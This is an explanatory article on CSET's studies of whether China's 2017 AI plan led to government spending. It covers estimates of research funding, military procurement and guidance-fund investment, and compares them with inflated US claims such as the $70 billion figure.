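# CSET's studies of whether Chinese AI plans turn into spending

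## The 2017 AI plan and the claims about China's spending

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. It opened in early 2019 to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and their consequences for security. Its founding money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a grant of $55 million over five years. The Chinese government publishes ambitious plans for artificial intelligence, but outsiders have trouble finding out how much money follows. CSET researchers addressed this problem in two main studies. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimated what the Chinese government spent on AI research and development, and a 2021 report examined state-backed investment funds.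 Both studies rely on Chinese official documents, which CSET also translates.

A Chinese plan can be an order, with duties and money attached, or a signal of what Beijing would like others to do. Reading a plan as a forecast of spending assumes that it is an order. People who do business in China tend to describe something in between. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China observed in an event notice, *China's AI Ambitions*, that a top-level plan guarantees nothing, but that State Council papers usually prompt local governments and private companies to act quickly. CSET's studies are attempts to replace such impressions with measurement.

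### What the plan commits officials to

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 8, 2017 and released it on July 20. Its main goal is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The interim goals were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025.

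The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 target is about $145 billion at the rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar that Acharya and Arnold use. For "related industries", the targets for the same years are 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. The plan does not define the boundary between the two categories. All six figures are targets for industry size, which depends mainly on what companies sell, and none is an amount that a government body has committed to spend.

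The plan's section on resources gives no yuan figure. Officials are to "fully use existing finances" and existing policy funds, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy. The passage's heading describes financial support as guided by the state's financial administration and "dominated by the market". Much of the money is to come from angel investors, venture funds and "social capital", which in Chinese fund documents means any money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned firms and banks.

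China's State Council was far more specific about organization. In its covering notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it told every provincial government and ministry to "carefully implement" the document. The closing part of the plan gives overall coordination to a leading group on science and technology reform and puts the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of the major research projects. It also creates an AI Plan Implementation Office inside the ministry and calls for yearly implementation plans, annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation. The plan attaches no penalty to a missed target, and its DigiChina translators called it "aspirational". It thus obliges officials to divide up tasks and report on them, but leaves the amount of money to later decisions by ministries, provinces and investors.

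Some of the activity would also have happened without the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy began to act only afterwards. If the industry reaches 1 trillion yuan in 2030, that alone will not show that officials carried out the plan. Showing that they did requires tracing money and activity to government decisions.

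### The channels through which central money flows

Such tracing is possible because central science funding runs through a small number of known programs. In 2014 the State Council announced a reform that merged hundreds of overlapping schemes into five channels, which Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, and Acharya and Arnold both describe:

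- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) gives grants to scientists and is the largest funder of basic research.
- The National Key R&D Programs pay for applied research and development through open calls, with specific technical targets.
- Guidance funds are public-private investment funds that government bodies set up to earn returns and serve industrial policy.
- The Megaprojects concentrate money on breakthroughs in a few technologies that the government considers strategic.
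- The Bases and Talents program supports laboratories and research centers and recruits scientists and engineers.

Colvin and colleagues chose these five because applicants compete publicly for the awards, so a paper trail is likely. Much government support falls outside them. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and public universities receive separate, steady funding, companies get tax breaks and subsidies, and defense research has its own mostly secret budgets. Provinces and cities also run programs that imitate the central ones, often with no visible central involvement.

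The 2017 AI plan relies heavily on these existing programs. Its "1 + N" formula combines one new AI Megaproject with a number of programs already under way, including the National Key R&D Programs and the NSFC. Because the Megaproject was new, it is a fairly good test of whether the plan led to spending. In October 2018, fifteen months after the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology opened the Megaproject's first call for proposals, which according to Acharya and Arnold offered 870 million yuan ($126 million) for up to 39 projects. This part of the plan did lead to a funding call, but the amount was far below the figures then circulating in Washington.

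### The $70 billion figure

The best known of those sums came from Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. On July 26, 2018, Jamieson told an Air Force Association breakfast that "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" was $12 billion in 2017, and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Pawlyk (2018) reported in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* that Jamieson then invited listeners to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending".

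Jamieson did not specify government money or research, and the Air Force never published the method behind the estimate. "Total spending on AI systems" could include a bank buying software or a city buying cameras. The rest of the speech suggests that Jamieson used such categories loosely. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Jamieson as saying that China aimed to have a domestic industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash" by 2030. That figure closely matches the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the core industry. If the figure came from that target, Jamieson described the industry's planned size as cash.

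Market research from the same period makes the estimate look high even on a broad definition. IDC (2017), which tracks technology markets, put worldwide spending on AI systems at $12.0 billion in 2017, the amount Jamieson gave for China alone. The match may be a coincidence, but IDC also forecast worldwide spending of $57.6 billion in 2021, less than Jamieson expected China alone to spend in 2020. Either the two counted different things or one of them was badly wrong, and without a published method nobody can tell which.

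Commentators soon described the number more specifically than Jamieson had. Acharya and Arnold trace this shift to articles such as a July 2019 opinion piece in The Hill by Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman, which compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development in fiscal 2020. The comparison set an unexplained total for a whole country against a single department's research budget. By the time CSET's estimate appeared, MIT Technology Review described the $70 billion as a projection of Chinese government spending that "floats around" Washington and whose origin was "something of a mystery".

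The American figures in such comparisons were shaky too. Pawlyk's article put the Pentagon's AI effort in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but then cited a count by the research firm Govini of some $2.4 billion in AI spending in fiscal 2017, about a third of the $7.4 billion spent on emerging technologies.

Policymakers relied on these comparisons. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that a US government commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had said in November 2019 that China was investing more in AI than the United States. The newspaper added that a lower estimate would weaken part of the case for raising American spending. CSET tested the belief that Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, and estimated that it spent a few billion in 2018.

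### From announcement to result

Three months before CSET published that answer, Colvin and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, wrote that Chinese authorities had announced large planned expenditures, but that it was unclear how much of the money was being spent, who supplied it, who received it and what it bought. Their working hypothesis was that Chinese documents and press reports were too vague about timing, sources and purpose for a credible comparison with US federal spending. The 2019 paper explains how to test that hypothesis but does not yet report a result.

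Under this test, a Chinese expenditure is comparable with US federal AI research spending only if it comes from the central government, goes substantially to AI, goes substantially to research and development, and is an actual outlay. Colvin and colleagues applied the test to a fund of about $15 billion that the city of Tianjin had announced for its AI industry, which American press coverage had compared with federal research spending. The fund appeared to fail nearly every condition, since the money was local, had no research focus and was not an outlay, and the total was not an annual figure either. To check whether the amount was plausible as research spending, they compared it with all research and development in China in 2017, by companies and government together, which came to $260 billion. If the whole fund had been spent on research in one year, one city's AI research would have made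 up about 6 percent of the national total. The $70 billion figure, if read as research spending, would equal more than a quarter of China's 2017 research spending in all fields.

Colvin and colleagues also graded announcements by how close the money was to being spent. "Aspirational" expenditure is a desired amount with no annual budget, or one that depends on events largely outside the government's control. "Planned" expenditure has yearly budgets, but no authority has yet appropriated the money. "Actual" expenditure covers both money already spent and money appropriated and so likely to be spent. This last category is too wide for judging whether a plan has been carried out, because a ministry or a fund can hold money for years without using it. A finer sequence separates the two, and runs differently for grants and for funds:

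| Step | Research grants | Guidance funds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Government names AI as a priority | Government names AI as a priority |
| Announced target | Call for proposals with a proposed sum | Target size: what the fund says it will raise |
| Money secured | Approved budget | Capital raised: what investors have committed or paid in |
| Money spent | Final accounts | Capital invested: what has gone into companies or projects |
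| Output | Papers, patents, working systems | Products, sales, research by the companies |

Spending can fall short of the plan at every step. A ministry may never issue a call, or outside investors may decline to join a fund. A fund that raises its capital may take a decade to invest it, and a company that receives the capital may spend it on buildings. Foreign newspapers report the figures at the top of the table because they are the largest and the easiest to find.

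### Shanghai's 100 billion yuan fund

Shanghai's AI fund shows how this happens. On September 17, 2018, at the opening of the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the municipal government said it would launch a fund of about 100 billion yuan ($14.6 billion), according to CGTN's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018). The founders held a signing ceremony the next day. The announced amount was more than a hundred times the sum in the AI Megaproject's first call a month later.

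Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, soon compared Shanghai's "$15 billion over 10 years" with the $2 billion over five years that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was devoting to AI. Those figures work out to $1.5 billion a year for Shanghai and $400 million for DARPA. CSET's *China's AI spending difficult to compare, harder to assess* quotes Allen's conclusion that a provincial government might outspend the US federal government.

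The fund opened on August 31, 2019, at the close of the next year's conference. It started with 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) and planned to grow to 100 billion, according to He (2019), *Shanghai launches AI investment fund*. Spread over ten years, the starting sum is about $140 million a year, roughly a third of DARPA's rate. Acharya and Arnold cite the fund as one that began work with only a tenth of its target. Even a tenth may overstate what it had, because *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019), a report on the launch by the state news agency Xinhua, calls the 10 billion yuan an "initial target scale". On that wording, the fund had replaced a large target with a smaller one and could have raised any amount up to 10 billion.

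The source and use of the money further weaken the comparison with DARPA. Two state-owned groups, Guosheng and Lingang, led the fund, and private equity firms such as Yunfeng Capital joined them. Colvin and colleagues count state-owned companies as businesses because nobody can say what fraction of their spending is the government's. By that rule, much of the fund would not be government money. A Guosheng vice-president said in China Daily's *Shanghai launches AI Investment Fund* (2019) that the fund would invest in AI companies with their headquarters or main operations in Shanghai. This made it different from a research budget, since companies can spend such investments on sales staff and offices as well as research.

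Other sums announced the same day included both ordinary public spending and credit. The city promised to subsidize key AI projects at 30 percent of their investment, up to 20 million yuan each. Banks and the AI company Yitu signed agreements with the city for 50 billion yuan of credit, which borrowers would have to repay. A reader who added that credit to the fund's long-term target could have reported 150 billion yuan of support for AI in one city, although the fund had not yet made any investments.

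In January 2026, three of Shanghai's funds of funds, which invest in other funds, chose 17 new sub-funds, six of them for AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) gives the sub-funds' combined size as 22.89 billion yuan, of which the funds of funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion, about a fifth. The rest has to come from other investors, and both amounts are still only planned.

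Xinhua put Shanghai's AI industry at more than 70 billion yuan in 2019, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts it above 550 billion. The later figure exceeds the 400 billion yuan that the 2017 AI plan set as the 2025 target for the whole country's core AI industry, but Shanghai is probably counting businesses that the State Council would have placed among the "related industries", for which the national target was 5 trillion. The total does not show how much of the growth came from the fund, from other public money or from companies that would have expanded without either.

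## The 2019 estimate of government spending on AI research

China's Ministry of Finance reports what the government spends on science each year, but not how much of it goes to AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore estimated AI's share from programs that publish descriptions of their projects. They multiplied that share by the ministry's research totals for 2018 to get a figure of a few billion dollars.

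According to the ministry, central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) on science and technology in 2018. That total includes administration, social science and the popularization of science, so Acharya and Arnold counted only three categories as research and development: basic research (64.9 billion yuan), applied research (175.7 billion) and "technical research and development" (196.0 billion), which they treat as experimental development. The three total about 437 billion yuan, or $63.3 billion. As a check, they compared the ministry's figure for 2017 with one from the National Bureau of Statistics and found a difference of about 13 percent.

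### Basic research

Acharya and Arnold used NSFC grants as their sample of basic research. These grants account for 40 to 47 percent of the basic research spending that the ministry reports. In Dimensions, a database of research grants, they searched titles and abstracts for 20 terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They found 1,268 grants for 2018, worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the $3.8 billion total.

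The NSFC's grant categories led to a similar estimate. Its main grant program awarded 11.15 billion yuan in 2018, including 139 million for "AI" and 219 million for "automation". AI made up 1.2 percent of the total, and the two together made up 3.2 percent. Acharya and Arnold settled on a range of 1 to 3 percent, which comes to between 650 million and 2 billion yuan when applied to all basic research funding. They also found AI terms in 3.2 percent of academic articles published in China in 2018, which suggests that the NSFC's share is not unusual.

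### Applied research and development

The pool for applied research and experimental development is much larger, at 371.8 billion yuan, and the evidence is thinner. Acharya and Arnold reviewed 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, issued between October 2018 and August 2019. The calls offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 sub-projects, less than 4 percent of the pool.

The sub-projects carry no AI label, so Acharya and Arnold counted them by two standards. The strict standard required a description to mention artificial intelligence, intelligent systems or an AI method, and 22 sub-projects (3.7 percent) met it. The generous standard required only a word such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous", even if it appeared only in the description of the parent program, and 85 sub-projects (14.3 percent) met it.

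These percentages are shares of sub-projects, not of money. The calls give a total for each program but no breakdown by sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that every sub-project within a program received an equal share. That put AI's share of the money at 3 percent under the strict standard and 13 percent under the generous one. They then lowered 13 to 10, because much of the additional money was for robots and "smart" infrastructure, where hardware may take up most of the cost. Three to 10 percent of the whole pool is 11 to 37 billion yuan ($1.6 to $5.4 billion). At 13 percent, the upper figure would have been about 48 billion yuan ($7 billion).

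### Defense research

China does not publish a budget for defense research, but the ministry's total for science and technology is 308.8 billion yuan larger than the sum of its itemized lines. In *Science* in 2014, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao attributed a similar gap in the central government's accounts to defense agencies, and estimated that nearly 60 percent of that money went to research and development. Acharya and Arnold made the same assumption. If the whole gap was military, which they consider highly unlikely, defense research came to about 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence on how much of it concerned AI, so they assumed 1 to 10 percent, roughly as in the civilian programs, which gives 1.8 to 19 billion yuan.

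### The total and the claim it rules out

| Part | Spending pool, 2018 | AI share | AI spending | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan ($90–290 million) | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan ($1.6–5.4 billion) | Low |
| Defense research | Up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan ($0.3–2.7 billion) | Very low |
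| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan ($2.0–8.4 billion) | Very low |

Acharya and Arnold ask readers to treat these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates and not to cite the components on their own. But they rule out much higher spending with moderate to high confidence. They cannot tell from the evidence whether the total was $2 billion or $8 billion, but $30 billion would be hard to reconcile with what they saw.

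The ministry itemized about $63 billion in public research and development, less than the $70 billion that Americans were quoting for AI alone. Even $20 billion for AI would have been nearly a third of the total, more than twice the share found using the generous keyword standard. For that figure to be right, Beijing would have had to be neglecting the many other technologies it had promised to support or hiding a great deal of research spending. Acharya and Arnold find neither likely. Officials were under pressure to raise research spending, which gave them a reason to overreport it rather than hide it.

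For the United States, Acharya and Arnold used published plans for fiscal 2020, which included nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon. The total falls in the middle of their range for China, and they concluded that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the years differ and only the Chinese figure includes local governments. The Pentagon's figure for fiscal 2019 was only about $1.4 billion, so a comparison with that year would have made US spending look lower relative to China's.

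Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* called the estimate the first systematic analysis of public data its author had seen, and repeated the warnings about the estimate's uncertainty.

### How far the weak points matter

The calls for proposals are a poor match for 2018. The European Commission, whose database Acharya and Arnold used, says projects receive final approval three to five months after a call. On that schedule, even the earliest call in the sample would not have produced an award until January 2019. Acharya and Arnold took only a percentage from the calls, not an amount, so the mismatch causes an error only if AI's share changed between the two periods. If that share was rising, they probably overstated it for 2018.

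Dividing the money equally among sub-projects could make the estimate too high or too low. The keywords are a bigger concern because the sub-project descriptions were so brief that searches for specific methods, such as "neural network" or "deep learning", found nothing. The count therefore depends on general words like "intelligent", which Chinese officials apply to many kinds of equipment.

The defense estimate contains an arithmetic error. In an endnote, Acharya and Arnold divide the 308.8 billion yuan into 88 billion of central money and 300 billion of local money, which add up to 388 billion. The total is probably right, because it equals the ministry's overall figure minus the itemized lines, so the local part should probably be about 221 billion. More importantly, most of this presumed military money is local. Sun and Cao studied only central spending, but Acharya and Arnold included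 local money, partly because military science spending would otherwise appear to have shrunk since 2011. If they had counted only the central 88 billion, their ceiling for military AI research would have been less than $0.8 billion instead of $2.7 billion.

The split between civilian and military research is open to objection. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, so a civilian grant may pay for work that the military later uses. This weakens any comparison of civilian spending alone. It affects the total less, because the total includes both parts. However, the total would still omit AI research that the military funds from its separate defense budget.

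None of these problems is large enough to raise the estimate to tens of billions of dollars. Even if the unexplained defense money was 388 billion yuan and AI accounted for 13 percent of both applied and military research, the total would be only about $12 billion.

### A stricter count

Two months after CSET published its estimate, the IDA group that had set out a method for such comparisons reported its own results in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The group found just $138 million of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that was potentially comparable with US federal AI research.

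Much of the gap comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues borrowed the categories that the US government uses to report its spending on computing research. Under those categories, a project counts as AI only if AI is its main subject and no other category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis, fits it better. They collected award announcements for 62 National Key R&D Programs, worth 22 billion yuan, and used a keyword search to find 61 projects. When they read the descriptions, many mentioned AI but had little or nothing to do with it. Only 11 projects qualified, worth 162 million yuan ($24 million), or 0.7 percent of the money.

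Another 33 projects, worth 610 million yuan, were in neighboring categories. Adding them would raise the share to 3.5 percent, close to the 3 percent that Acharya and Arnold used as their lower bound. Their lower bound therefore fits a fairly broad definition of AI that includes robots, networks and data systems. If the 0.7 percent share held for all applied research and development, spending on AI would be about $0.4 billion, not $1.6 billion or more.

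Colvin and colleagues also rejected that last calculation. The NSFC and the National Key R&D Programs account for only about 10 percent of China's civilian public research spending, and the rest is harder to examine. Both teams had also chosen programs where they knew AI research existed, so it may be less common elsewhere. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public data.

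Colvin and colleagues' estimate of $138 million is a lower bound, and the US figures show how much their definition leaves out. For fiscal 2020, federal agencies requested $654 million for civilian projects in the AI category and another $319 million for AI work in other categories. The two teams nearly agree on basic research, since Colvin and colleagues put AI at 1.0 percent of the NSFC money they examined. They make a strong case against the lower end of CSET's range and against treating the range as a measurement, but their criticism does not support the claim that China was spending tens of billions.

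### Signs that money followed the 2017 AI plan

Because the 2017 AI plan names no sum for research, Acharya and Arnold tested a foreign claim about spending rather than a Chinese promise. They covered only one year, which is not enough to show whether spending rose after the plan, though their work contains two hints about that.

The first is in an endnote. Using the same database and search terms, they found that the NSFC's AI-related grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. Most of that period came before the plan, so the growth fits the view that the plan joined a trend already under way. Some of the growth may reflect researchers who had begun to describe their work as AI.

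The AI Megaproject is better evidence. Colvin and colleagues found that after the 870 million yuan call of October 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology named 33 institutions that had won awards but did not publish the amounts. Universities or government institutes led all but two of the projects. Colvin and colleagues judged that 10 of the 16 research tasks were truly about AI and, by dividing the budget equally among the tasks, assigned those 10 a total of 540 million yuan ($82 million). That sum covered the projects' full duration, which is usually three to five years for Megaprojects. The plan had therefore produced a new program with named recipients, but the annual sums were small and nobody outside the government could confirm the payments.

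### What the Chinese military buys

CSET returned to military spending in 2021, this time using procurement notices. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies had published between late March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts. The researchers searched them for 14 keywords, including "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 contracts. They removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI or autonomy, which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the 18,354.

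Unlike a plan or a call for proposals, a contract award shows that a buyer has chosen a supplier. Most of the purchases were modest. The contracts ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data. About a third involved intelligent or autonomous vehicles, though it is often unclear from the notices whether a vehicle steers itself or has a remote pilot.

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. That is 1.9 percent of the PLA's equipment budget, which they put at about $86 billion. Only 205 of the contracts listed a price, and at the reported average of $240,000 those total roughly $50 million, so the estimate is not the sum of the contracts.

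They call the result a floor because the biggest AI projects are probably secret, but it could be too high. A share of contracts equals a share of money only if AI contracts are, on average, as large as the others. Most of the contracts came from state-owned defense companies and other bodies, not the PLA's service branches. About one in 20 of the branches' public contracts involved AI, and that share would imply spending of more than $4 billion.

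These are also purchases, most of them of finished products, whereas the 2019 estimate covered research and development, which can include years of work on systems that no army ever buys. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless treated their $1.6 billion and the earlier $2.7 billion ceiling for defense research as the two ends of one range, and judged that China's military AI spending was about equal to America's. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* led with that comparison. The $1.6 billion and the $2.7 billion could overlap or add up, but they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. The $2.7 billion was also the least certain component of the 2019 estimate.

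The study strengthens the objection to separating civilian from military AI. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and many had received money, equipment or other help from the state. Some public support for civilian companies therefore helps produce military products.

### Estimates since 2019

Acharya and Arnold planned to refine their estimate in the following months, but CSET does not appear to have published a second edition. Their range remains the most complete public estimate of government spending on AI research in China, but it is now far out of date. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts the 2025 budget for all science and technology at 1.24 trillion yuan, about 50% more than the government spent in 2018. If AI had kept its 2018 share, the range would have grown to between $3 billion and $12 billion.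 If that share had also doubled, the top of the range would be about $24 billion. The finding that spending in the tens of billions was implausible therefore holds for 2018 but cannot be assumed to hold for 2025.

Recent estimates are much larger because most of them cover spending other than research. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that China's AI capital spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, and Tech Wire Asia puts the government's share at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion). This is probably the most useful recent figure for total public AI spending, but it is a forecast, and KrASIA's *China's AI spending could hit RMB 700 billion* notes that most of the 600 to 700 billion was for data centers and energy. A year later, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described preparations to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers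 over five years. That also averages 400 billion yuan a year, and the government had not yet spent it. The analysis of public AI investment in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the United States and Europe but not China.

Governments also put large sums into equity investment, which is separate from research funding. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, cites research that traced about $184 billion from local government venture funds to nearly 10,000 AI-related companies over a decade. That averages some $18 billion a year, more than twice the top of CSET's range for research in 2018.

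## The 2021 study of guidance funds

The estimate of research spending leaves out the money that Chinese governments invest in companies, much of which goes through guidance funds. A central, provincial or local agency sponsors each fund, sets its fundraising target, pays part of the total from the agency's budget and seeks the rest from other investors. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021), CSET's main study of the subject, reports that most funds aim to get 70 to 80 percent of their capital from these other investors. This money is called "social capital" in Chinese fund documents.

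Guidance funds are commonly limited partnerships, the usual legal form for venture capital worldwide. The general partner runs the fund and chooses its investments, while the limited partners supply capital and share in the profits or losses. The general partner may be an institution set up by a government agency, a state-owned investment company or an outside professional firm. To attract limited partners, a sponsor may give up part of its return or agree to absorb their losses.

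Some guidance funds invest directly in companies, factories or industrial parks. Others put money into sub-funds, which raise more money and then invest. A provincial fund in Zhejiang, for example, planned to contribute 1 billion yuan to a 10 billion yuan fund for "specialized towns". Officials can therefore announce large totals while contributing only a small share. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020) cites a consultant who had heard local governments boast that 20 billion yuan of budget money could bring in 500 billion. The use of sub-funds also makes national totals hard to interpret, because money that passes from one guidance fund to another could count as capital in both.

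### A first estimate of fund investment in AI

In an appendix to their 2019 memo, Acharya and Arnold estimated the most that guidance funds could plausibly have invested in AI in 2018. They did so because Western observers often cited the funds as evidence that China was far ahead in public AI investment. The calculation has four steps:

1. They identified 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or on strategic or emerging technology. The funds' target sizes totaled $628 billion.
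2. Public reports suggested that guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would give these 48 at most $209 billion.
3. The "Big Fund", a national fund for the chip industry, had been investing about 20 percent of its capital each year. At that rate, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
4. They assumed that 5 to 20 percent of this went to AI, about twice AI's share of research grants. The result is $2 to $8 billion.

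The Big Fund invested unusually fast. Most funds plan to spend their capital over as long as ten years, and a rate of 10 percent a year would halve the estimate from between $2 billion and $8 billion to between $1 billion and $4 billion. The estimate also includes every investor's money. If sponsors supplied only 20 to 30 percent of the capital, their share of the original estimate was between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion, although state-owned investors probably supplied much of the rest.

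Guidance funds buy stakes in businesses, which is not research spending. Acharya and Arnold knew of no rule that reserves the money for research, and they likened it to private investment in AI companies. A fair comparison that included guidance funds would also have to include American equity investors, and Acharya and Arnold expected that comparison to favor the United States. The $2 to $8 billion happens to be close to their range for government research spending, but the two figures measure different things.

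Later evidence suggests that CSET's upper bound may have been too low. The research that Haag cites implies an average of about $18 billion a year for AI-related companies, more than twice that bound. The 48 funds would have had to put 45 percent of their $40 billion into AI to reach that amount in 2018. The average also covers other years, and "AI-related" may be a broad label. But unless those differences explain the whole gap, at least one assumption that Acharya and Arnold considered generous was not generous enough.

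### The documents behind the 2021 report

Luong and colleagues studied how well guidance funds work in general and did not update the AI estimate. They read hundreds of Chinese-language documents, most of them from November 2014 to November 2020. These included regulations, audit reports, news articles, interviews and market research.

Luong and colleagues graded their sources by how closely each one reflects the official position. Ministries, the National Audit Office and the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily are "authoritative". State-supervised newspapers and academic journals are mostly "quasi-authoritative", and private research firms and independent media are "non-authoritative". The grades do not measure accuracy. Luong and colleagues warn that an authoritative source may be incomplete or wrong, and they take their national totals from Zero2IPO, a private research firm in the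 lowest category.

Some of the study's most damaging evidence comes from government auditors, who could inspect the funds' accounts and had no obvious reason to invent failures. But auditors look for problems, so their examples may be worse than the average fund. An appendix gives longer translated excerpts so readers can check the quotations. The study is inconsistent about the value of a fund manager's abandoned contract, which is 10 billion yuan in the main text and 10 million in the appendix.

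### From target size to investment

In the first quarter of 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target size of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent of that target. Luong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to local government debt, a slowing economy and stricter regulation. Before 2018, according to Caixin, some local governments had raised capital for their funds from shadow banks, which lend outside the normal banking rules. New regulations in April 2018 made this harder.

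Outside investors were scarcer than the sponsors had planned. For 2016, the National Audit Office reported on 235 government investment funds in 16 provinces. In CSET's translation, "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which seems to mean that 85 percent of the funds had no outside investors. In a 2023 academic article, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia instead take the audit to mean that private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised. The phrase "funds in place" could refer to either the investment funds or the money raised. Outside money was short on both readings, but quoting the 15 percent figure without noting the ambiguity could mislead readers.

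Much of the social capital the funds did raise came from the state. Auditors in Shandong found that the government and provincial state-owned enterprises had supplied 80.52 percent of the capital in four provincial funds. Two of those funds, with 6 billion yuan between them, had no other investors.

The Big Fund is the clearest example. Wei and colleagues report that it raised 138.72 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, against a target of 120 billion. The Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 23 percent and the state tobacco company 14 percent. Luong and colleagues quote a Chinese commentator who says no private capital took part in that phase. Acharya and Arnold say the Big Fund is not a guidance fund, because the central government uses it to invest directly, but both later teams treat it as one. Either way, the government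 can fill a fund that it considers important enough, but the fund then lacks the private investors whose interest in profit was supposed to keep its managers careful.

The capital that funds raised did not always reach companies, though it would still count as capital raised. By the end of 2014, 14 provinces had not used 84 percent of the venture capital money they had raised since 2009. National auditors reported in 2018 that six of the 36 venture capital guidance funds they checked in 11 provinces had never made an outside investment. According to China Banking News, an audit found that the China PPP Fund held 88.7 percent of its paid-up capital, some 63.9 billion yuan, in wealth management products at the end of 2017.

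When funds did invest, they tended to choose established companies. A state-supervised financial newspaper reported in 2018 that 6 percent of guidance fund investments were at the seed stage and 19 percent at the start-up stage, compared with 42 percent in expanding companies and 31 percent in mature ones. Even the start-up category may include fairly large companies, since regulations from 2011 allow a "startup" to have 300 employees and annual sales of 30 million yuan. Slow approval is one reason the funds favored established companies. The economist Guan Qingyou argued that guidance funds could hardly take part in deals as fast as those of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that completed two funding rounds worth more than 3.5 billion yuan in four months of 2017.

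Government control adds to the caution, because officials answer for losses of state money but gain little when a risky investment succeeds. Government departments had directly appointed the management companies of 122 of the 235 funds in the 2016 audit. In a 2019 Zero2IPO survey, government finance or state-asset departments had the final say on investments in 29 percent of funds.

### The case for the funds

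Despite these problems, Luong and colleagues conclude that the model "should not be casually dismissed". One reason is that guidance funds can supply patient capital, meaning money that investors do not expect back soon. Technology companies often run short of cash between developing a product and mass-producing it, and private investors in China tend to prefer quicker returns. The Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund has a 15-year life, which its chairman called the longest among its peers.

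In Weifang, a city in Shandong, officials created a fund for a local company that had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but could not afford to mass-produce it. The fund supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt, so the company would have to repay nearly 90 percent of the money. Support from other funds is also meant to be temporary. Caixin reports that guidance funds are supposed to withdraw five years after investing in a venture capital firm, but the general manager of the Beijing fund thought technology startups needed at least five or six years to show results.

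The funds were also becoming more professional. By 2018, many had handed management to experienced private equity or venture capital firms. Some had relaxed their rules on local investment. A few years earlier, funds had commonly required 70 percent of their money to stay in the area. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required 50 percent and some required only 40 percent. In Suzhou, the founding partner of one investment firm said that a government-backed fund it ran had only private limited partners.

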